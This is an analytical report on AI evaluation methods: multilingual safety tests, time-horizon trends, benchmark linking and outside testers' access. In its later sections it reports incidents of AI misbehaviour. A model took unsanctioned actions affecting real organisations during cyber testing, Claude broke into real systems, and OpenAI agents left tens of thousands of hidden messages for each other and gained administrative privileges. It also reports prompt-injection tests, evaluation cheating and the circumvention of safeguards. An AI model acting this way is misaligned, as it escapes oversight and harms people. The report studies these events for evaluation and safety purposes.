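In the second exercise, Vij and colleagues tested the open-weight models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, many of which tried to get the models to help with crime, reveal private information, break copyright or ignore their instructions. On average, annotators found 85% of one model's responses acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, although privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in several other languages. The exercise also included hacking tests with over 130,000 prompts, according to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations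 Across Global Languages* by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network's former name).

Singapore's institute ran the language tests for everyone, while Japan's and Australia's repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computing systems. Each institute then judged the responses in one to three languages. Differences between languages could therefore come from the models, the translations or the judges. Vij and colleagues examined cases where the verdicts in English and another language differed, and attributed over 80% of them to real differences in the models' responses. This is encouraging, but most languages had few annotators and the results come from a single run.

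Local law caused some of the problems. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese responses as if the users were immigrants from Hong Kong living in Canada. One literally translated prompt no longer tested whether the model would refuse to violate copyright, because it involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, on which Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

For the third exercise, Seah and colleagues gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for help with fraud, and in others an innocent request led the agent to a web page or file with hidden malicious instructions. One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. With one run of 156 tasks, a score near 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so most small differences between languages could be due to chance.

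The pass rate also mixed up safety and skill. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task or could not carry it out, and about 30% of innocent tasks in English ended in technical failure. Agents seemed to resist hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but after a closer look the Canadian annotators concluded that the agents were simply worse at following instructions in Farsi. The annotators expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. France's institute concluded that testers should report results for each type of task separately.

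Annotators also handled doubtful cases differently. Some chose pass or fail for every task, while others more readily marked a task as impossible to assess. Annotators also disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. One agent's English pass rate is 57% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's. Treating the unassessable cases differently could easily produce a gap of that size.

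In the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office started with identical settings for two open models, then each changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than anything else. With the standard prompt, one model solved about 68% of the puzzles in Intercode and about 11% in Cybench, a harder set. Two alternative prompts made no significant difference in the overall analysis, and neither did removing one of the agents' tools. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues caution that this may not hold for more capable models, which could make better use of a higher limit.

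Even a careful report can give readers a wrong result. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues identify model E as the one that did worse at high temperatures, but in their closing recommendations they name model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary for the public, also names model F. The detailed scores indicate that model E did worse, so someone who followed the summary would adjust the wrong model.

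### What to keep for a later test

By the time someone doubts an old score, the company may have withdrawn the model. Nobody can then repeat the test, but other testers can regrade the old transcripts with a better grader. Testers can run an open-weight model again years later if someone has kept the files. In both cases, they need much more than the published score. Most of the list below comes from the Network, which asks testers to keep full transcripts of both the model's work and the AI grader's marking.

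| What to keep | Why a later tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and the company that hosted it | Hosts may run the same model in a compressed form or limit how much text it can take in |
| Settings, including temperature, reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on | In the joint exercise, temperature alone cut one model's hacking score by 39% |
| Prompts, including those the testers dropped | Others can judge whether each model had a fair chance |
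| Tools the model could use | Without its tool for running Python, one agent used about 13 times as many tokens |
| Limits on tokens, time and attempts | A capable model may solve more with a larger budget |
| Questions, their split into tuning and final sets, and the version of the test code | Correcting a file name can turn failures into successes |
| Transcript and result for every attempt | Paired comparisons and the search for faults both depend on them |
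| Grader, its instructions and transcripts, and the human marks used to check it | A new grader may be stricter than the old one |

Human marks deserve more attention than they usually get, because testers can use them to check a new grader when the old one is gone. An old grader that was a commercial model may also be unavailable. Testers can then run the new grader on the answers that people marked at the time and measure how far its marks differ from theirs.

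Testers should also label each run by purpose. Otherwise, someone may later mistake a trial run with a half-finished prompt for the final result.

Shared software makes this record much easier to keep. Inspect, the UK institute's free testing program, and Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that Singapore used for the joint exercises, send questions to models, handle errors and save the results in a standard form. Both come with many benchmarks installed. If two institutes use the same program, one can rerun the other's test without rewriting the code, but it will also repeat any mistake in that code. The hacking puzzle with the wrong file name would mislead agents in both London and Canberra, and the matching scores would look like confirmation. For important findings, it is therefore worth having one institute write its own version of the test.

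### What to publish

Publishing everything would make results easiest to check, but it would also make contamination more likely, and published questions about weapons or hacking could help the people the test is meant to guard against.

According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, except for hazardous material and details of how testers got around safeguards. This seems right for most of the record. A tester can publish the settings, the number of questions, the grader's error rate and a few harmless examples without revealing the rest.

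NIST has launched a programme that tests models on questions their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outsiders cannot see the questions either, so they cannot spot a wrong file name or an expired copyright. Another institute could inspect the questions in confidence, and the testers could release them after they stop using them.

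The joint exercises fall short in a different way, because no outsider can rerun the tests and check whether "Model A" really passes 46% of the tasks. Vij and colleagues put their test questions online and named the two models, but did not reveal which model got which score. Seah and colleagues did not name their models. Withholding this information is understandable in exercises about method, and may have made it easier for governments to take part.

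### Questions still open

In February 2026, Network members listed what they agreed on, including that testers should state uncertainty, describe each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They also listed five unresolved questions, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Three of the questions were what to do first when money is short, what to share, and how to test whole AI systems. By July, INESIA, Canada's institute and Singapore's institute had each published a proposal on one of these.

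The other two questions are whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, and how flexible a standard report form should be. A theory of harm would help testers of hacking ability identify which skills an attacker lacks, but it would add little to a general science quiz. The report form matters more for international assessments. With a rigid form, experts can find the same information in every report, but agent tests and multiple-choice tests produce different information.

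The Network's July guide also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and which parts of the record a tester with little money should keep first. Transcripts seem the best choice, since testers can recover much of the rest of the record from them, including prompts, tool use and the length of each attempt.

The Network plans to take up agents next. The July guide leaves them out because they raise extra questions about the software around the model and the closed environment in which it runs. The third joint exercise had already shown that testers must examine what an agent does along the way as well as the outcome. For example, testers should not call an agent safe if it starts to send a stolen password and does no harm only because a tool is broken.

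Whole systems are harder to test than models alone. The ministry's chatbot might consist of a model, a filter for dangerous questions and access to patients' records, and a score for the model alone does not show how these parts behave together. Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments and a mix of fixed rules, AI graders and human judges, according to UK AISI. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) notes that many parts of such tests have to be tailored to one application. Tailoring makes results harder to compare, because the better a test fits one hospital's chatbot, the less anyone can learn from its score about another hospital's chatbot.

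## How results from changing tests are joined into one series

When a benchmark saturates, testers replace it with a harder one, which interrupts the record of progress over time. The best models already score about 95% on GPQA Diamond, for example, so they can gain only about five more points, however much they improve at science.

Since 2024, leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that differences this small could be random noise. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, then helped write a harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. The UN Panel reports that top scores on it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, but Understanding AI puts the best score at its release at 13.4%, so the two accounts start the series at different scores.

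The leading score would drop from about 90% to about 10% at the switch to the new test, although the models had not become worse. To join the two sets of results, analysts need something that both tests have in common. They can use the time people need for the tasks, models tested on both, or old models rerun on the new test.

### Time horizons

METR times skilled professionals on its tasks and treats the time they need as the measure of difficulty. A six-hour task that METR adds in 2026 is then on the same scale as a six-minute task from 2024, even if no model has been tested on both.

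The time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task's time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. The professionals have about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would probably need less time.

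METR then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve that relates success to task length. METR (2026), in an analysis of its own statistical choices, gives the curve as:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the probability of success, t is the time people need for the task, and h is the model's time horizon. β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A program searches for the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. The same formula is easier to read as odds:

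odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. On a two-hour task, the model's odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50%. On a 30-minute task they are 4 to 1, or 80%, and on an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%. The model's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. If the curve were flatter, with β = 0.6, the 80% time horizon would be 12 minutes, but the 50% time horizon would still be two hours.

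A model with a two-hour time horizon may still fail some tasks that take people less than two hours. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. It found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The doubling time comes from comparing the time horizons of models released at different dates. For two models it is:

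doubling time = days between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one doubling every 151 days. METR fits a line through many models instead of two and gets a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023.

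### What a new task set does to the trend

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It removed or changed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table shows time horizons in minutes before and after these changes, with 95% intervals. METR calculates the intervals by redrawing the tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time.

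| Model | Old task set | New task set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The additional long tasks reduced uncertainty most at the upper end. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

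The new task set also lowered METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The two-model calculation, which uses GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, gives 172 days with the old figures and 151 with the new ones. More than 80% of that difference comes from the lower figure for GPT-4. Revising the figure for a 2023 model can therefore change a government's estimate of how fast AI is improving now.

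METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. If so, each doubling time describes progress on a slightly different set of tasks, and neither is a mistake.

### When models outrun the longest tasks

The task set from January 2026 contains no task longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. According to METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Overestimated tasks are overrepresented among those with the longest estimates, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

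Other errors make time horizons look too short. METR's task times come only from people who finished the task, so a task that many people failed looks easier than it is. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28–47%.

By March 2026, estimates at the top of the scale had become very uncertain. Cotra attributes the wide interval around METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to a nearly saturated task set with few very long tasks. Tasks that a model almost always completes provide very little information about the model's upper limit.

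The 12-hour figure also depends on choices that the interval does not reflect. It falls to seven hours and 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had made public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, which makes contamination a less likely explanation. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks, a kind of work at which the model seems especially good.

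Failing at easy tasks can raise a model's time horizon. The fitted curve has a single slope, so a few failures on very short tasks make the whole curve flatter, and a flatter curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. METR tried several other reasonable curves, and their 50% estimates for this model differed by a factor of about 1.5.

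The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 worked in a similar way. An extra term in the calculation had made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so progress looked somewhat faster than it was.

In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the expanded task set nearly saturated. In June, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a quick test before release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on what the model can do, although the model still sometimes failed to interpret subtle instructions. METR judged the results consistent with the existing trend, and some additional evidence from Anthropic supported that judgement. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but the judgement shouldn't then count as evidence that the trend has continued.

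METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's own account of the update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

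Timing people on long tasks is expensive. If five people each try a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for up to 200 hours of skilled work to measure the difficulty of that one task. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a task set that needs 40-hour tasks now would need 400-hour tasks a year later. Each person timed on one of those tasks would need 10 working weeks. METR may therefore have to rely more and more on estimates of how long tasks take, which are the weakest part of the method.

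### Linking tests through shared models

Item response theory is a statistical method that can compare people who sat different exams, and it needs no human working times. For AI models, the basic formula is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly. θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When θ and b are equal, P is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply P rises with ability. METR's curve has the same form, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR sets the difficulty by timing people, while item response theory estimates it from which models answer correctly.

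The research group Epoch AI uses a model of this kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and treats each one much like a single question. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all predicted benchmark scores unchanged. It therefore makes no sense to say a model with 166 is 1% better than one with 164.

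An invented example shows how two tests end up on one scale. Models X and Y take test A, and models Y and Z take the harder test B:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | not tested |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | not tested | 73% |

Let a be 1 for both tests and let the difficulty of test A be 0. Rearranging the formula gives:

θ − b = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

1. Model X scores 50% on test A. ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0, so its ability is 0.
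2. Model Y scores 88% on test A. ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) is about 2, so its ability is 2.
3. Model Y scores 27% on test B. ln(0.27 ÷ 0.73) is about −1, so test B is one unit harder than Y is able. Its difficulty is 3.
4. Model Z scores 73% on test B. ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) is about 1, so its ability is 4.

Z is four units above X, though they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that Z would score 98% on test A and X about 5% on test B. If both models are still available, anyone can check these predictions.

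The example also shows why a saturated benchmark hides progress. The gap between X and Y is two units, as is the gap between Y and Z, but on test A Y scores 38 points more than X, while Z would score only 10 points more than Y.

However, the result depends on the formula. In this version, a weak model's score can fall to zero, but a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options, such as GPQA Diamond, gets about 25%. The best score on GPQA Diamond has risen from 36% to 95% since 2023. With a = 1, that rise is 3.5 units if we ignore guessing and 4.4 units, about a quarter more, if we allow for it.

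### How errors grow along the chain

Every score in the chain has a sampling error. With a = 1 and n questions of equal difficulty, the standard error of the gap between a model's ability and the test's difficulty is:

standard error = 1 ÷ √(n × P × (1 − P))

With 100 questions per test, this is 0.20 for X on test A, 0.31 for Y on test A, and 0.23 for both Y and Z on test B. The distance from X to Z depends on all four scores. If their errors are independent, they combine to:

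√(0.20² + 0.31² + 0.23² + 0.23²) = 0.49

So Z is between three and five units above X, with 95% confidence. Now suppose testers keep adding new tests, and each time the old leader scores 27% on the new test and the new leader scores 73%:

| Tests in the chain | Distance from first model to last | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 units | 0.37 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 2 | 4 units | 0.49 | 3.0 to 5.0 |
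| 5 | 10 units | 0.74 | 8.6 to 11.4 |
| 10 | 20 units | 1.02 | 18.0 to 22.0 |

The error grows with every link, but more slowly than the number of links, because random errors partly cancel. This assumes that no score is systematically wrong.

Suppose that Y's training data contained some of the answers to test A, and that without them it would have scored 73% instead of 88%. Its true ability is 1, but the analyst doesn't know about the leaked answers and puts it at 2. As a result, the analyst puts test B's difficulty at 3 when it is really 2, and Z's ability at 4 when it is really 3. Every model that joins the series later through test B is also rated one unit too high. If the same thing happens at each of the nine links in a chain of 10 tests, the measured distance is 20 units when the true distance is 11.

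Such errors probably tend to make a linked series overstate progress rather than understate it, unless the testers have kept their questions private. The model that connects two tests is newer than many others given the old test, and the old test's questions have had more time to spread online.

Several connecting models, preferably from different companies, are better than one. With four models like Y, only one of them contaminated, the error from contamination falls from one unit to a quarter of a unit, and the standard error of the distance from X to Z falls from 0.49 to 0.36.

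It is much better to introduce the new test while models still fail a good part of the old one. A connecting model that scores 98% on the old test has a standard error of 0.71 there, compared with 0.20 for one that scores 50%. The tester would need almost 13 times as many questions to measure the first model as precisely as the second.

Converting one scale into another is also a form of linking. Naam used time horizons converted from Epoch index scores and found that benchmark trends imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI recorded. Conversion error may explain some of that gap, but it would have to be very large to explain most of it.

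### Running old models again

The most direct solution is to give old models the new test, which requires neither human completion times nor a chain of links between tests. But old models are often no longer available. When METR changed its task set, it remeasured only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series. Companies had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. Some other models had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend.

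METR filled the gap at the start of the series by joining the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new figures for later models. The combined series has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old series. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both series start with the same three figures.

METR tested one version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI retired those models. An institute that knows when a company will withdraw a model can plan to test it on new tasks before then, or ask the company to keep a copy available to testers.

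Testers must also decide which tools an old model may use. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, the best outside software around a model raised average success by almost 40% in late 2024. If a tester runs a model from 2023 with tools from 2026, the result shows what people can do with that model now. Measuring how fast AI was improving in 2023 requires a run with the tools of that time. Both results are worth recording, but in separate series.

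### A government series

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is an example of a government body turning its own tests into a public series. It covers more than 30 systems that the institute had studied since November 2023, including models released between 2022 and October 2025. Unlike an international assessment, it mostly reports the institute's own results and does not review the wider literature.

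The institute normally ran each task 10 times per model. Its charts show the best score any model had achieved up to each date, and many include error bars. These are some of the main trends:

| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% in late 2023 | over 40% in mid-2025 |
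| Success on 11 tests of skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers | under 5% in early 2023 | over 60% in summer 2025 |
| Score on open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% lower in 2022 | 60% higher in 2025 |
| Expert time needed to get around safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The institute also used METR's method on hacking tasks. It found that the length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every eight months. The institute calls this an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter.

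Comparing a model's score with experts' scores helps readers interpret it, but can mislead them when they compare subjects. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions, so a model with a perfect score would beat the biologists' score by 163% but the chemists' by only 108%. Part of the difference between the biology and chemistry lines can therefore come from the experts' scores rather than from what the models know.

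Another weakness of lines that show the best score so far is that they can never fall and they pick out lucky results. If five models are equally good and each score has a standard error of five points, the highest score will be almost six points too high on average. Repeated runs reduce this problem but do not remove it, because all the runs use the same tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute names another error that makes progress look slower. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. If the later version was better, the early part of the line is too high and the slope is too shallow.

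The institute does not name the models in its results and keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret. It has good reasons for the secrecy, but outsiders cannot use its models to link its series to METR's or Epoch AI's. The institute could link them itself and publish the conversion without naming the models.

The institute plans to publish regular editions. If a later edition uses new tests, it is well placed to join the new results with earlier ones because it holds the old tasks, transcripts and model names.

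### What one scale hides

Critics of a single index point out that AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others. Epoch AI's figures support them. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Lee also reports separate indexes for mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, and software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A government worried about AI-written malicious software would rank the two models in the wrong order if it used the general index.

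The choice of measure can also change the answer to a policy question. The Trends Report estimates that open models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months on a general index and about eight months on METR's tasks. The institute suggests that developers of open models may tune them more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or that these models have more trouble with long tasks.

Publishing the parts along with the total addresses most of this criticism, although each part is less certain because it rests on fewer tests. A general index is still useful for a general question, such as whether progress has sped up.

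METR accepts the related criticism that its tasks lean heavily towards software. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *METR Time Horizons* checks the speed-up in METR's series against the Epoch index, which covers a wider mix of tests, and finds that progress on that index also became about twice as fast in early 2024.

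This provides some support, but the two series could have the same fault. Companies train their models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, and if they did more of this from 2024 on, both lines would become steeper even if performance on ordinary work did not improve as much. Tests of a different kind are a better check. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and according to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

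Tasks such as designing an evaluation are hard to put on a scale of human working time. A person might spend a day on one and produce something useless, so time alone is not a good measure of how hard the task is to do well. For now, it seems better to report these tasks separately than to include them in the main series.

A capability series also provides little information about safeguards, so it cannot replace a measure of risk. The UK institute compared models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Governments need a separate series for safeguards, such as one that tracks how long an expert takes to break them.

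A high index score does not mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index.

Defenders of capability tests reply that low scores can still rule out some risks. If a model cannot complete the early steps of a cyberattack even with good tools and many attempts, it is unlikely to carry out the whole attack alone. This argument is strong when applied to weak models, but it fails when testers cannot find the upper limit of a model's ability, as happened to METR with Claude Mythos 5.

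### Changing a measure without losing the past

A series that never changes will saturate, so the people who run it need rules for replacing tests. The most important rule is to run the old and new versions side by side for a while. When METR switched to the UK institute's testing program Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old software and the new. From the old software to the new, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences were well within the uncertainty intervals, but a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better with the old software.

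METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software and got nearly the same time horizons. It could therefore attribute most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance. Without these runs, nobody could have separated the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software.

Testers should begin the overlap before the old test saturates and include models of different strengths. They should also decide in advance which kinds of tasks may enter the new set, so that the mix of difficulties does not shift by accident. Some old tasks should stay in the new set if their answers have not leaked.

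Every result also needs a version number for the tasks, the software and the calculation. METR calls its two series Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 and has published the data for both. Mixing figures from the two can show more growth than either series does alone. GPT-5's time horizon is 1.5 times that of o3 on the old task set and 1.8 times on the new one. Comparing o3's old figure of 94 minutes with GPT-5's new figure of 214 minutes would give 2.3 times. This could easily happen if one edition of an assessment quoted the old figure for o3 and the next quoted the new figure for GPT-5.

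When a past figure changes, the old and new values should appear side by side with the reason for the change. METR's public list of corrections gives the date of each one. The reason should say whether testers corrected a mistake or chose different tasks, because a mistaken value should not be used again, while a value replaced after a change of tasks is still valid for the old set.

An assessment team that quotes someone else's series can follow the same rules with little extra work. When the series changes to a new version, the team can use that version to recalculate the previous edition's figures, then print both the original and recalculated figures in the edition where the change happens. If no model has results on both tests and nobody can run the old models again, the team should leave a gap in the line and start a new line.

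## What outside testers cannot see

Even careful linking cannot make a series of results reliable if testers never get access to the strongest models, or if models behave differently during tests. Both problems came up repeatedly in 2026.

### What each level of access allows

Most outside testers use the same public interface as everyone else, so they learn what ordinary users can get from a model. Their scores are a minimum for what the model itself can do. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable refuses a question about a virus, a tester learns that the safeguards worked but not whether the model could have answered without them.

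Some testers get a model before its release or with its safeguards turned off. They can measure its ability more fully, but their results do not describe the finished product. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, it deliberately gave the model internet access, and the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That figure is therefore not the rate at which the model would take such actions in ordinary customer use.

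Testers can also ask for a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, and look in them for dishonesty that its answers don't reveal. The UN Panel points out that outsiders can check such methods on closed models only if companies give trusted evaluators deeper access. Outside testers often lack even a model's full written reasoning, which is why AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis.

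Company records can contain things that no planned test would find. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic came across transcripts that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth case, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

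Records only help if someone reads them. From May 2026, OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for each other inside its test environments. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000. OpenAI did not know about the messages, and it learned that agents had gained administrative privileges only because of a service outage on July 4, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. An outsider who had asked OpenAI in June what its agents were doing would have got an honest but wrong answer. After the attack on Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

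The terms of access also affect what the public learns. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers never see a review that a company has vetoed, so a series of such reviews could look more favourable than it should. METR expects different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

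| What the tester has | What the tester can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get, and a minimum for the model's ability | What the model can do without safeguards |
| The model before release or without safeguards | What the model can do, possibly before the public gets it | How the finished product behaves |
| Full reasoning, activations or weights | Whether there are warning signs that the answers do not reveal | How the model behaves in ordinary work |
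| Company records | What the model did inside the company | Events that nobody recorded or found |
| Only statements about an unreleased model | That the model exists, and whatever the company chooses to disclose | Almost everything else |

### How testers get access

AISI tests models before release only if companies agree. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, though AISI did later test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. A series of assessments that relies on consent can have gaps, and these may not be random, since a company has most reason to withhold a model when it expects an awkward result.

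Testers sometimes cause a break in a series of scores themselves. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. By October 1 it could resume most of its work, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of each run, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A model with less access to the internet may solve fewer hacking tasks. To compare scores from before and after the pause, AISI should run some older models under the new rules.

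The US government's testing institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to major new models before release. In August 2026 the White House added a framework that lets companies submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release. The review covers hacking ability. The Center for AI Safety reports that officials briefed the large AI companies on the framework but do not plan to publish its details. Senate Democrats called for a public framework, and a conservative think tank filed a freedom of information request for the existing one. Officials describe the scheme as voluntary, though the government has tried several times to restrict access to particular models on national security grounds.

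An international assessment can make little use of results from a secret framework. Its experts can't tell whether two models were given the same tests, or whether a model the government cleared had passed any test relevant to their question.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, which includes trying to make them misbehave, and to document the results. If the documents are not enough, the European Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to examine it. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. It asks them to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified one. The Act's duties and the Commission's right of access, which is the strongest in law, apply to models on the EU market. They largely exclude models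 that companies use only for internal work, which are the models outsiders know least about.

Despite such laws, the UN Panel finds that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

### Why a series of public models gives the wrong dates

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites people who say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. These sources are anonymous, but there are more than two dozen, and public events support their account. For example, an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

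An invented timeline shows what such a gap does to a series. Suppose the best public model can complete tasks that take a person 10 hours:

| Date | Event | Longest task in the public series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A company's internal model first completes 40-hour tasks | 10 hours |
| 1 April | A national institute tests the model in confidence | 10 hours |
| 1 July | The company releases the model | 10 hours |
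| 1 August | Outside testers publish their results | 40 hours |

The public series records the 40-hour capability seven months late. If the length of task that the company's internal models can complete doubles every four months, its newest internal model can complete tasks of about 135 hours by the time the public series records 40 (40 × 2^(7/4)).

A constant delay shifts every date but leaves the growth rate correct, whereas a changing delay also distorts the growth rate, so analysts could mistake a change in release policy for a change in the technology. Suppose the true doubling time is four months, and companies become more cautious, so the delay grows from one month to seven over two years. The public series then shows only 18 months of progress in 24 months, or 4.5 doublings instead of six, and analysts would calculate a doubling time of 5.3 months. If the delay instead shrinks from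 seven months to one, the series shows 30 months of progress in 24, and the doubling time appears to be 3.2 months.

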